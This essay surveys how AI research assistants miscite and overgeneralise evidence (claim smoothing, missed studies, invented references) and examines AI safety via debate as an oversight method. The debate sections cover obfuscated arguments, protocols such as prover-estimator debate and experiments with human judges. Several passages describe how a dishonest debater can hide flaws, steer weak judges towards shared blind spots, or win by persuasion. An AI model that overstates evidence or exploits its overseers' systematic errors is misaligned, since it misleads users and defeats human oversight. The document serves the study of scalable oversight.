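With 99 labelled citations and a tolerated miss rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If a new unsupported citation comes from the same population as the labelled ones, its score is equally likely to land in any of 100 positions among them. In at least 90 of those positions it falls at or below the threshold, so the method catches it with at least 90% probability. Statisticians call this split conformal prediction. The guarantee holds even if the verifier is bad, but a threshold high enough to catch 90% of the unsupported citations will then also flag many good ones.

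The guarantee holds only if the calibration examples come from the same population as the citations being checked. Goo and colleagues first calibrated the threshold on easy cases, in which the cited passage came from the right paper but plainly had nothing to do with the claim. On harder cases, where the passage was on topic but still failed to support the claim, the threshold designed to catch 90% caught only 37%. Real miscitations tend to look like the harder cases. Calibrating on a human-labelled sample of the bad citations a system actually produces restores the guarantee, but it also flags more sentences for review. With the threshold set on easy cases, the method flagged about 3% of OpenScholar's cited sentences and 6% of PaperQA2's, so these figures probably understate how much reviewing is needed.

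The misleading sentence about the invented trial would pass even a perfectly calibrated threshold. The researchers ran their chosen verifier on 843 yes-or-no questions about the conclusions of medical studies, and its verdicts were almost unrelated to the right answers. They had expected this, since the verifier was built to compare a sentence with a passage and does not account for dropouts.

### Claim smoothing

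Singha Roy and colleagues describe a fault they call smoothing, which is subtler than a false citation or a missed study. They count a claim as smoothed if it is a conclusion drawn from several pieces of evidence, some of that evidence supports at least part of it, and the conclusion as a whole is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants. For example, the claim "The drug prevents relapse" would be smoothed if it cited both the invented trial and the larger one that found no benefit.

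To measure this, they extract the main conclusions from a report and collect the full text of everything it cites. One AI agent searches those documents for evidence that supports each conclusion, and a second searches for evidence that limits or contradicts it. The method groups the findings by topic, with supporting and opposing evidence together, and a model scores each conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, where 3 means material smoothing and 4 or more means severe smoothing.

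They applied the method to seven current systems on four sets of research questions. In every combination, at least 22% of the conclusions showed material smoothing or worse. The largest set, ResearcherBench, gave these results:

| System | Material or severe smoothing | Severe smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 28.9% | 3.2% |
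| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST (open source) | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu (open source) | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

DR Tulu is Ai2's successor to OpenScholar, so building on a careful design did not solve this problem. The absolute rates should be treated with some caution, because two people who independently scored 73 of the claims gave identical scores to 58% of them. One of the two agreed with the model on 62% of the claims it had marked as materially smoothed. A stricter reader could reasonably halve some of these figures, but Gemini's result would look good only to a reader who rejected a great many of the model's judgments.

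Smoothed claims often followed one of a few patterns. Some combined findings that nobody had tested together, for example by adding up the computing time that three techniques each saved in their own setting. Some extended a result beyond the conditions in which researchers had obtained it. Others presented a question as settled, with phrases like "definitively proves". Smoothing was more pronounced when the user asked which of two approaches was more promising. This kind of question, which judges often ask, encourages the system to pick a winner and drop the qualifications.

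The tendency to overgeneralise predates research agents. Singha Roy and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Peters and Chin-Yee, who examined about 4,900 summaries that ten language models wrote of scientific texts and found them nearly five times as likely to overgeneralise as summaries written by people.

Because the systems rarely open what they cite, the researchers gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of the documents they had cited. They separately tested instructions to match the strength of each claim to its evidence. Luna's share of materially smoothed conclusions fell only from 29% to 26% with the instructions alone and to 23% with the documents alone, but it fell to 12% with both. For Sonnet 5, the combination cut the share from 61% to 25%. The revised claims mostly kept the same takeaway and added the missing limitations.

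### Systematic reviews, where omissions can be counted

Systematic reviews, the most formal kind of evidence synthesis, give researchers a rare chance to measure how completely an AI system gathers evidence. Human reviewers compile a list of studies by searching several databases and screening every result against written criteria. Researchers can then compare the AI system's list with the reviewers' list.

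Clark, Barton and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis*, gathered such comparisons. They searched five databases in January 2025, found 3,071 records and kept 19. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping* gives their main results. AI systems missed between 68% and 96% of the studies when searching. The median error rate was 10% for wrongly including a study, 28% for wrongly excluding one, 14% for extracting data and 27% for assessing the risk of bias, the task in which a reviewer would notice that the invented trial left out 8 patients.

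The results on search come from older systems, some of which had no search engine. In one early comparison, *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, GPT-4 retrieved 15 of the 109 papers in a group of published reviews, and 29% of the references it gave were invented. Current systems should do much better, but a more recent overview, *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, concludes that language models can write a database query but can't yet retrieve or screen papers alone rigorously enough for a systematic review.

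Screening goes better when people stay involved. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* reports that AI-assisted screening keeps 87.8% to 95.8% of the relevant studies. In a review with 50 eligible studies, that would mean losing between two and six. It correctly rejects only 44.2% to 80.9% of the irrelevant studies, so people still have many to remove. In *Translation readiness of model-based synthetic tabular data in healthcare*, the commercial tool Elicit assisted with screening and found all 37 studies that manual screening had included. One success on one topic doesn't establish a general rate, but it shows that AI-assisted screening doesn't always miss relevant studies.

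Extraction errors can look small or large depending on how one counts them. One study cited in *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Evidence Synthesis* found AI-assisted extraction 91.0% accurate across 9,341 data items from 63 studies, which leaves about 840 wrong items. In the meta-analysis *Effects of Low-Carbohydrate and Ketogenic Diets on Anaerobic Performance in Competitive Athletes*, the reviewers checked Elicit's first drafts against their own reading and found discrepancies in only about 0.9% of the fields, but these affected 3 of the 15 studies. A meta-analysis pools one or two numbers from each study, so a single wrong field can matter if it contains one of those numbers, such as a relapse count.

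Human reviewers are an imperfect standard for judging AI systems. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* notes that missing and wrong entries can remain even when two people extract the data and settle their differences. Some of the AI systems' apparent errors may therefore be the reviewers' own. Reviewer error could plausibly explain part of the disagreement over extraction and risk of bias, which involve judgement, but it could hardly explain a search that misses two thirds of the literature.

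### What checking the citations costs and what it misses

Defenders of research assistants reply that these problems shouldn't worry a careful judge, because she can always check the citations. This is an advantage over the single adviser, since a doctor who follows the link to the invented paper may find the 8 missing patients herself.

Checking takes considerable time, however. In Hirsch and colleagues' validation study, trained graduate students needed about 10 minutes to decide whether one sentence was properly supported, even with the relevant material already in front of them. At that pace, checking one claim for each web address cited per question in Rao and colleagues' data would take nearly seven hours for OpenAI's agent, which cited 41, and about nineteen for Google's, which cited 113. These estimates are rough, because an expert who only wants to confirm a number will be faster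 and one who has to get past a paywall will be slower. Rasheed and colleagues argue that a research agent is useful to science only if checking its claims takes far less effort than producing them. They describe independent evaluators who spent hours on a paper by The AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes them up, before finding that the paper's "improved training efficiency" had required 23% more computation.

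No judge will check every citation, so in practice she checks a sample. If one citation in ten is unsupported, ten random checks have about a 65% chance of finding at least one. Random checks help her assess the report as a whole, but she learns very little from them about the particular claim her verdict depends on. She would do better to pick out the two or three claims that would change her mind if they were false, and read their sources carefully.

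Even a judge with unlimited patience would miss some faults by following citations, because they lead only to sources that the system chose to cite. They don't lead to the larger trial, or to search results that the report left out. Amani and colleagues found that a non-trivial share of the claims in chatbot answers drew on search results that the answers didn't cite, so she can't see everything that shaped the text. Following citations also wouldn't reveal one-sided selection. According to Singha Roy and colleagues, other researchers have found that deep research agents tend to give one-sided answers to debatable questions, and that a single misleading document can be enough to produce a false conclusion. Following the link to that document would confirm only that it exists and contains the claim.

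Checking may also make the judge surer than she should be, as it did the participants in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment. A doctor who opens five links and finds the numbers accurate has learned that the system copies numbers correctly, but she may believe she has also learned that the drug works.

The doctor needs a search for the evidence that the summary lacks. The sceptical agent in the smoothing study does part of this. Singha Roy and colleagues gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the extracted evidence for and against the models' own conclusions and asked them to revise their reports. The revised reports scored 4.4 and 12.0 points higher on a checklist written by experts, compared with gains of about one point or less from revising without new material. They were also two to three times as long as the originals, which makes it easier to satisfy more checklist items. The sceptical agent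 reads only the documents that the report already cites, so the doctor would now learn about the 8 missing patients but still not about the larger trial.

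## Why debate is expected to favour the truth

A research assistant's report can mislead the doctor partly because nobody gains by looking for what it left out. In a debate, a second AI system wins if it persuades the judge that the first system's answer is wrong, so it has a reason to mention the 8 missing patients or the larger trial that found no benefit.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on work that people cannot grade. Two systems, Alice and Bob, each answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave her the most useful true information, and the other loses. In the original design, Alice and Bob choose their own answers and may agree, whereas experimenters often assign one side a wrong answer to see whether it loses. After training, users could take a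 system's answer without holding a debate.

The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". This claim needs four premises:

- A false claim rests on at least one flaw small enough for the judge to check.
- The opponent can find that flaw.
- The opponent gains by exposing it.
- The judge recognises the flaw when she sees it.

If all four hold, a liar should lose to a competent opponent, and training systems to win should teach them to tell the truth. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as empirical, so it could be true for some questions and false for others.

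### Checking one part in 1,024

Suppose a hospital registry has records for 1,024 patients, and Alice claims that 300 of them relapsed. The true number is 290. The judge can check one record in a minute but has no time to check them all.

The judge asks Alice to divide the patients into two groups of 512 and state the number of relapses in each. Alice answers 160 and 140, which add up to the 300 she claimed. Since the true total is 290, at least one of these numbers must be wrong. Bob has counted the records and points to the wrong one. Alice then divides that group in two, and Bob again points to a half with a wrong count. Ten such splits reduce 1,024 patients to one. Alice has now claimed that this patient relapsed, but the judge opens the record and finds that he did not.

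Alice cannot avoid this ending, because a wrong total always has a wrong part at the next level down. If she had told the truth, any record Bob chose would have confirmed it. The judge can reach a verdict on the whole registry by doing ten additions and opening one record. If Alice had misstated only one record and the judge had opened one at random, the judge would have had about a 0.1% chance of catching the error. Irving and colleagues describe the same method for counting prime numbers, where the judge only adds, subtracts and checks whether a single number is prime.

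Most arguments don't split this neatly, but a debate can still follow one path through them. In an example from the same paper, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears a full comparison of the two places. She shouldn't decide as soon as she feels sure, because she might have chosen Bali after Bob's first statement without thinking of the passport. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change her mind.

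### What the mathematics proves

Irving and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem by replacing the judge with a program that must run in polynomial time. This means its number of steps grows like a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square, instead of doubling with each added symbol.

On its own, this program can answer only the questions it can compute quickly. If an AI system gives it an answer with evidence, it can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, like a large sudoku. If two opposing systems debate for enough rounds, it can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is finding the best move in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. An amateur can't find that move, but she can count the score after two strong players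 have finished the game.

The theorem assumes optimal play, meaning that both debaters always find the best possible statement, however long the search takes. It also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. The theorem shows that, in principle, a weak judge need not limit how hard the questions can be.

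They also ran a small experiment with programs in all three roles. The judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When two debaters who could see the whole image took turns choosing pixels to reveal, one arguing for the true digit and one for a false digit, the judge's accuracy rose to 88.9%. Accuracy was only 74.4% when the liar didn't have to name a false digit at the start and stick to it. The debaters could select pixels but couldn't fake them, so the experiment supports debate where the evidence is genuine and the judge just hasn't seen it.

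Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how much of a debate the judge has to read. They define Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge must inspect, from the question and the transcript, to reach the right verdict whatever the dishonest side does. In their basic method, one debater, Alice, writes out every step of a computation, and the other, Bob, points to one step he says is wrong. If each step is a simple logical operation with two inputs, the judge reads the address of the disputed step and three more bits, for its inputs and its output. An address among 1,024 steps takes 10 bits, so the judge reads 13. For a billion steps, the judge would read about 33.

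They prove that for every problem debate can decide efficiently, this number grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. For a million-bit question, they put it at around 20. No method can do much better if the answer depends on every bit of the question.

This reduces how much the judge has to read but not how much the debaters have to write, and the theory again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the result holds without that assumption. The number of bits a judge reads is also a poor measure of human effort. She can check a logical operation in a second, but she might need a week to decide whether one step in a biological argument follows.

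### Is there a flaw small enough to check?

A false count in the registry can always be traced to a false statement about one patient, but many scientific conclusions don't depend on any single piece of evidence. A doctor may trust a drug because five imperfect trials, an animal study and a plausible mechanism all suggest that it works, and a flaw in one of them wouldn't refute the conclusion. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise all the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary. They expect this to work if the pieces of evidence combine by a simple rule such as addition, but are unsure about other cases. They also suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack weak evidence only if the other side has overstated it.

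Some knowledge is even harder to break into steps. An experienced radiologist may recognise a tumour without being able to explain how. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano distinguished conclusions that people reach by step-by-step reasoning from those they reach by generalising from many examples. Debate is designed to check the first kind. They observed that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something without being able to write an argument for it that a layperson could check.

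Accurate statements can also add up to a misleading answer, as when an adviser describes the invented trial without mentioning the dropouts. Barnes and Christiano's remedy is to let the opponent challenge whether the statements together support the answer. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a problem that this remedy doesn't solve. Even if the verdict is correct and every statement is accurate, a debater can frame the evidence in a way that shapes how the judge interprets it and what she decides later. For example, she might correctly decide that the trial doesn't establish a benefit but come away believing that the drug is useless.

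### Can the opponent find it?

Bob could expose the false count because he had counted the records. Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people and found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal flaw that neither side can locate. They call this an obfuscated argument.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be the product of smaller primes, although nobody has published them. The honest debater claims it has smaller prime factors and cites a test that proves this without finding them. The dishonest debater claims it has none, because there is none below some number X and none above it. At least one of the two claims about X must be false. If the honest debater could always tell which one, as the range got narrower, they could factor the number. No known method can do that in a reasonable time, so the honest debater can only reply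 that there must be a mistake somewhere.

A judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. Barnes and Christiano worried more about the physics questions they studied, because as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could answer every one of them with an obfuscated argument that looked just like an honest argument. The debater starts with a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then supports that claim with another of the same kind, and so on. If the answer is wrong, some of these claims will be false, but even the debater may not know which.

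Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and its conclusion depends on one that is wrong. If neither debater can find the wrong step, a judge who checks one step at random has a 0.1% chance of finding it. If she checks 100 steps, she has a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. She would also find nothing wrong in a sound argument of the same length, so her checks barely help her tell the two apart. It doesn't help her if the honest debater insists that there must be an error, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument.

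Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless many steps fail. Debaters with realistic computing power can therefore settle far fewer questions than the PSPACE theorem seemed to allow, roughly those for which they could write out the whole argument. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no argument short enough to write out.

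### Two attempts to repair the game

In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate. As *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* summarises it, the honest debater needs only polynomial computation, and the dishonest one gains no advantage from exponential resources. A dishonest debater with far more computing power therefore can't win by setting the honest one an impossible task.

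The protocol assumes that the honest debater can go through the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this is a demanding assumption. Reasoning that is short in the form an AI system uses may be too long for the system ever to write out in steps a person could judge. Debaters would then have to split the problem into smaller ones and explore only part of it, which brings obfuscated arguments back. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the difficulty as one of unequal effort, in which a dishonest debater uses an easy strategy that leaves its opponent with a far harder problem.

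The same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 to address this. The prover splits its claim into smaller claims, and the estimator assigns a probability that each is true. The prover then picks one and argues that its probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one a person can judge. The estimator no longer has to find the false step, because it can assign 99.9% to each of the 1,000 steps, and a prover that can't locate the flaw in its own argument can't reliably pick out a wrong estimate.

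The guarantee assumes stability, meaning roughly that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in these probabilities. A long chain of reasoning can easily violate this assumption. If each of 1,000 steps independently has a 99.9% chance of being right, the whole chain has a 37% chance of being right. At 99.99% per step, that rises to 90%. Few people could tell those two levels of confidence apart. Barnes and Christiano had noticed something similar in their own debates, where the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about the last step to side with the honest debater.

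When the assumption fails, the protocol still shouldn't reward a dishonest prover, but an honest prover may be unable to win with a true claim, so the judge learns less. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a newer protocol and proves that it is instance-optimal, which means roughly that no other protocol could do much better on any particular problem without assuming more about the structure of human judgements. If so, further progress will depend on learning what that structure is.

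### Does the opponent gain by exposing it?

For debate to favour the truth, a debater that finds a flaw must also have an incentive to reveal it. Bob has one because he loses if Alice's false claim stands. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but this requires a definition of honesty that nobody has. Also, if both debaters could win, they might settle on the same convincing falsehood.

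The incentive could still weaken during training. Once both systems are honest, neither gets practice at spotting lies, so one that starts lying again might win for a while. Developers can make each system debate older versions of its opponent, though this isn't certain to work. Critics may also feel that rewarding systems for convincing people amounts to training them to deceive. Irving and colleagues share some of this unease, but reply that ordinary training already allows reward hacking and that debate at least rewards an opponent for objecting.

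In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) question whether competition is always best. They study debaters that don't know in advance which arguments will satisfy the judge and have to learn from her verdicts. In one case they construct, a true answer is safe from attack only if its defender picks the right one of two arguments, and earlier debates give no information about which one is right. Competing debaters can then give the wrong answer in half of the rounds, whereas cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. The case is artificial, so it shows that competition can backfire but not how often it would.

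### Will the judge recognise it?

A judge may examine a flaw directly and still not recognise it as a flaw. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tests whether rhetorical strategies give one side an advantage with human judges.

The judge may also not understand the subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice claims the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8. Bob defends the lemma, and they narrow their disagreement to a single inference. The judge doesn't know what its terms mean, but she may still be able to check its logic, just as anyone can see that if all zorks are green and this is a zork, it must be green. Because Alice said this was the first mistake, she can't move the dispute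 to another page. Irving and colleagues expect readers to find this example uncomfortable, and they ask whether a debater could sneak in a step that only looks logical.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) sets a more modest standard. Judges can miss some flaws as long as they are well calibrated, meaning their confidence matches their accuracy, or are at least not confidently wrong in ways a debater can exploit. Debate then leaves some questions open but is still useful for the others. Recchia and colleagues' overconfident participants would not have met this standard.

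Predictable mistakes are more dangerous than random ones. Suppose the judge of the registry always misreads the records from a small ward of 10 patients. If she checked records at random, she would be right 99% of the time. But Alice can put the false counts in that ward and win every time, because Bob can only lead the judge to a record that she will misread. Voudouris, in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, describes the general problem that debaters can steer the argument towards the judge's blind spots, and proposes a jury of human judges as a partial remedy.

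Juries are only a partial remedy because jurors can share the same mistakes. If each juror misjudges a step 30% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority of seven jurors is wrong about 13% of the time. But if a shared misconception gives each juror a 70% chance of misjudging a particular step, the majority is wrong about 87% of the time, which is worse than relying on a single juror. A dishonest debater would look for such steps. A larger jury therefore helps only if its members tend to make different mistakes, and Carro and colleagues read the theory as a case for diverse juries. UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* also aims only to reduce the problem, through design choices such as when to consult a person, whether to use counterarguments and how to train the judges.

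Wrong verdicts do more damage if developers also use them to train the debaters. When a system learns from labelled examples, *k* wrong labels need cause only about *k* extra mistakes, plus a smaller term. Lechner and colleagues prove that debate can be much more fragile, because *k* wrong verdicts can lead to a number of mistakes proportional to *k* times *d*, where *d* is the most mistakes the debaters could make while learning from a perfect judge. One likely reason is that the debaters see only the verdicts, never the correct answers, so they have little to check a wrong verdict against. This is also a worst-case result, and real training might go better.

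### When the deciding step is an experiment

The premises suit claims whose evidence already exists and can be divided into parts that can be checked. Suppose Alice argues that the invented trial establishes that the drug prevents relapse, and Bob argues that the trial doesn't establish this. Bob points to the 8 missing patients, and the judge confirms the numbers in the methods section. Alice replies that leaving them out is a recognised method, and Bob answers that the result would not be statistically significant if five or more of them had relapsed. If the judge can follow this last step, all four premises hold and Bob should win.

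Bob could also bring up the larger trial that the research assistant missed. Competition gives Bob a reason to search for it, but the search can still fail. If Alice and Bob are copies of the same model and neither knows of the trial, the judge won't hear about it.

Now suppose the question is whether the drug actually prevents relapse. If the larger trial doesn't exist, the debate may narrow to how many of the 8 relapsed, and if nobody followed them up, the judge has no record to check. Irving and colleagues observe that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin is never shown. They want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. Here the winning answer would be that the trial leaves the question open. This rule needs care, because debate would be useless if a debater could always win by arguing that nobody can know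 anything for certain.

Lechner and colleagues argue that missing facts matter more than missing computation. In the PSPACE theorem, an AI system is superior because it can compute what people can't. They doubt that any computer will solve the hardest cases of the problems in that theorem, because physics limits what a machine can do efficiently. They suggest that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and seems to solve a problem of this sort, probably succeeds because it has learned regularities in natural proteins. An AI system's main advantage over scientists may therefore be that it has learned facts about the world that they haven't. A debater can't break such a fact down into smaller claims that the judge already knows how to check. To check a predicted protein shape, somebody may have to measure the protein. The argument has less force in mathematics, where a long proof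 can be broken into steps.

Chance can undermine debate even when all the data exist. Irving and colleagues point out that in a simulation with random steps, a dishonest debater could choose the random outcomes so that each step looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely. Similarly, an analyst may decide which patients to exclude, which outcome to report and when to stop collecting data. Each choice can be defensible even though the analyst picked the combination that gave a significant result. Bob then can't point to a single wrong step. He could present another defensible analysis with a different result, which would be good evidence that the data don't settle the question. But as Irving and colleagues note about simulations, a dishonest debater could use the same tactic against a sound result.

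Fraud is even harder to detect, because the method assumes the records at the bottom are true. If the investigators invented the patients, Alice can correctly count the invented records at all ten levels, and the record the judge opens will match her counts.

A debate that ends without an answer can still identify what to find out next. Alice and Bob have reduced their disagreement about the trial to whether at least five of eight particular people relapsed, and the investigators may still be able to contact those eight.

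## Debate before human judges on scientific claims

Two recent experiments tested debate on scientific claims with human judges. In both, judges were right somewhat more often after a debate, but not after hearing from a single adviser. This comparison favored debate because both experiments used assigned consultancy, in which the adviser has to argue for a given answer even if it is wrong.

### Experiments with a hidden text, 2022 to 2024

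In the first experiments, which tested reading comprehension, judges answered questions about a long text they could not read in full, relying on debaters who knew it. As Carro and colleagues recount, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates in this setting did not make judges more accurate. Julian Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that training or selecting debaters for persuasiveness helped further. According to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), human judges in Khan's experiment reached up to 88% accuracy.

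When debaters can read a text that the judge hasn't seen, they can often settle the matter by quoting the passage that contains the answer. Experts in a scientific dispute seldom have this advantage. If the software also confirms that quotations are genuine, a dishonest debater can't invent one. Carro and colleagues cite a warning by Zachary Kenton and colleagues that verified quotes and privileged access limit how far these experiments can test the predictions of debate theory.

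In a dispute over a published paper, the judge can usually read the paper too, but she may lack the expertise to see what matters in it, such as the missing patients in the invented trial.

### COVID-19 and climate claims

Rahman and colleagues chose 68 judges from 650 candidates, 34 who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks.

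GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played both debaters and the single adviser, and it had reference sources to cite. Each judge gave an answer and a confidence rating, went through three rounds of argument in which they could ask questions, and answered again. A session took about 11 minutes. The researchers analysed 448 debates and 448 consultancies, with these results:

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Debate's lead at the end |
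|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

In the latest version of the paper, Rahman and colleagues also report human judgements of climate claims. They found that debate outperformed consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two topics. The lead on COVID-19 was 10 points, so the lead on climate was presumably about 4.

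Debate raised the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by 7 points. Its lead over consultancy was larger among mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate, while it made sceptical judges slightly more accurate. The paper's summary describes this larger lead as the greatest improvement, which is easy to misread. The lead among sceptics could also be due to chance (p = 0.2), and the researchers' test of whether the effect of debate differed between the groups was inconclusive (p = 0.13).

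The two groups also started out almost equally accurate, at 64% and 62% in the debate sessions. Someone's general view of COVID-19 was therefore a poor predictor of whether they would judge a specific claim correctly. The experiment shows that debate can help people who hold opposing views, but it is a weaker test of whether debate can overcome a belief that leads a judge to the wrong answer.

Debate's advantage over consultancy came mostly from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. Among mainstream judges, this happened in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Debate was not clearly better at correcting wrong answers. Among judges who were initially very confident in a wrong answer, 33% corrected it after a debate and 42% after a consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance.

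In consultancy, when the judge started with the right answer and the single adviser argued against it, only 49% of judges kept it. Among mainstream judges the figure was 39.5%, compared with 60.9% among sceptical ones. One possible reason is that people who distrust official sources also distrust an AI adviser, but the experiment didn't test this.

Debate also left judges better calibrated than consultancy did. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated probability and the truth, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering "50%" would score 0.25, so judges did only slightly better than that after debate, and did worse after consultancy.

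These figures also allow a rough comparison with open consultancy, the harder baseline, in which the adviser chooses its own side. In the COVID-19 sessions, judges were right about 84% of the time when the adviser was right and about 37% of the time when it was wrong. If judges reacted the same way in open consultancy, the adviser would have to be right slightly more than 70% of the time for them to match the result of debate. With an adviser that was right 90% of the time, they would reach about 79%. These estimates of judge accuracy could be too high, because a model's own mistakes may be harder to spot than those it is instructed to make. A better model might also produce better debates.

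Rahman and colleagues then replaced the human judges with AI models. Default GPT-4o reached 69.8% accuracy after debate, and Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model, reached 70.7%, both close to the human 70.1%. They also gave GPT-4o personas that matched the age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of the human participants. These judges reached 77.3%. When the debaters also knew the persona and could tailor their arguments to it, accuracy was 78.5%, so tailoring gave the false side no visible advantage.

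The paper suggests that judges with personas could help supervise advanced models. It is unclear why personas would make a model more accurate, though, since half of them included sceptical beliefs. The judges with personas also did not imitate people closely, as their verdicts after debates matched those of the human judges only about two thirds of the time. GPT-4o was also judging arguments that GPT-4o had written, so the experiment did not test a weak judge overseeing a strong debater.

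### Ten little-known developments

Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments on which most people have no firm opinion, including exascale computers, images of black holes and mirror-image versions of biological molecules. They wrote ten pairs of statements about each development, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three rounds of at most 100 words per turn.

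In the experiment, 507 people each judged one case. They first said whether they thought the development existed. Then they chose between the two specific statements, read a debate or questioned a single adviser, and chose again. They were not allowed to look anything up.

One pair concerned supersonic airliners. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, constraining an existing market. The false one was that the country funded exploratory research and then concluded that such flights were not viable. In the debate, one side cited Concorde and the 1973 ban, and the other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist.

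That reply sounds odd because the rules required a debater defending a false statement to argue from the matching false view of the whole topic, in this case that nobody had built reliable supersonic aircraft. A liar free to choose would probably admit that Concorde flew and argue only about the research funding. In Irving and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, judges also did better when the liar had to commit to a specific false answer. The rule therefore probably made the debates easier to judge than they would be if the liar could choose what to concede.

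The answer key is another weakness. The researchers wrote the statements from reliable sources, but no specialists verified them. The false statement about supersonic flight is close to the truth, since the US government did pay to develop a supersonic airliner until Congress stopped the funding in 1971. The statements also concern questions of fact that anyone could look up in a few minutes, and judging them is different from deciding whether a trial supports its conclusion.

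Accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6%, in the group that read a debate and judged alone (p = 0.028, corrected for multiple tests). After consultancy, it went from 51.25% to 48.75%. Yet the adviser raised people's average confidence more than the debate did, from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with 58 to 68.

### How much of the gain came from the debate

The debate group started below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, and the consultancy group started at almost exactly 50%. People who are guessing tend to move back towards 50% when they guess again, so if everyone in the debate group had ignored the arguments and guessed a second time, the group's accuracy would have risen by nearly 9 points. More than half of the 16-point gain could, in principle, be regression to the mean.

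The pattern of switching suggests that regression explains less than that. If people had switched answers at random, those who started out right would have switched as often as those who started out wrong. But 4 of the 38 people who started out right switched (11%), compared with 19 of the 54 who started out wrong (35%). A quarter of the group switched, and random switching at that rate would have raised accuracy by about 4 points. Most of the remaining 12 points probably came from the arguments, although an estimate from 92 people is imprecise.

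Two other groups provide a check. Both started close to 50%, read the same kind of debate, and gave an answer before discussing it with others. The table shows those answers. The numbers of people who switched are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Group | People | Before | After | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, judged alone | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4 | 19 |
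| Debate, later discussed with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 7 | 21 |
| Debate, later discussed with AI judges | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 14 | 18 |
| All three debate groups | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% | 25 | 58 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% | 18 | 16 |

Neither of the two additional groups improved significantly on its own, but together the 324 people improved by 10 points. Random switching would account for less than one point of that. Ten points is therefore a better estimate of debate's effect than the headline figure of 16.

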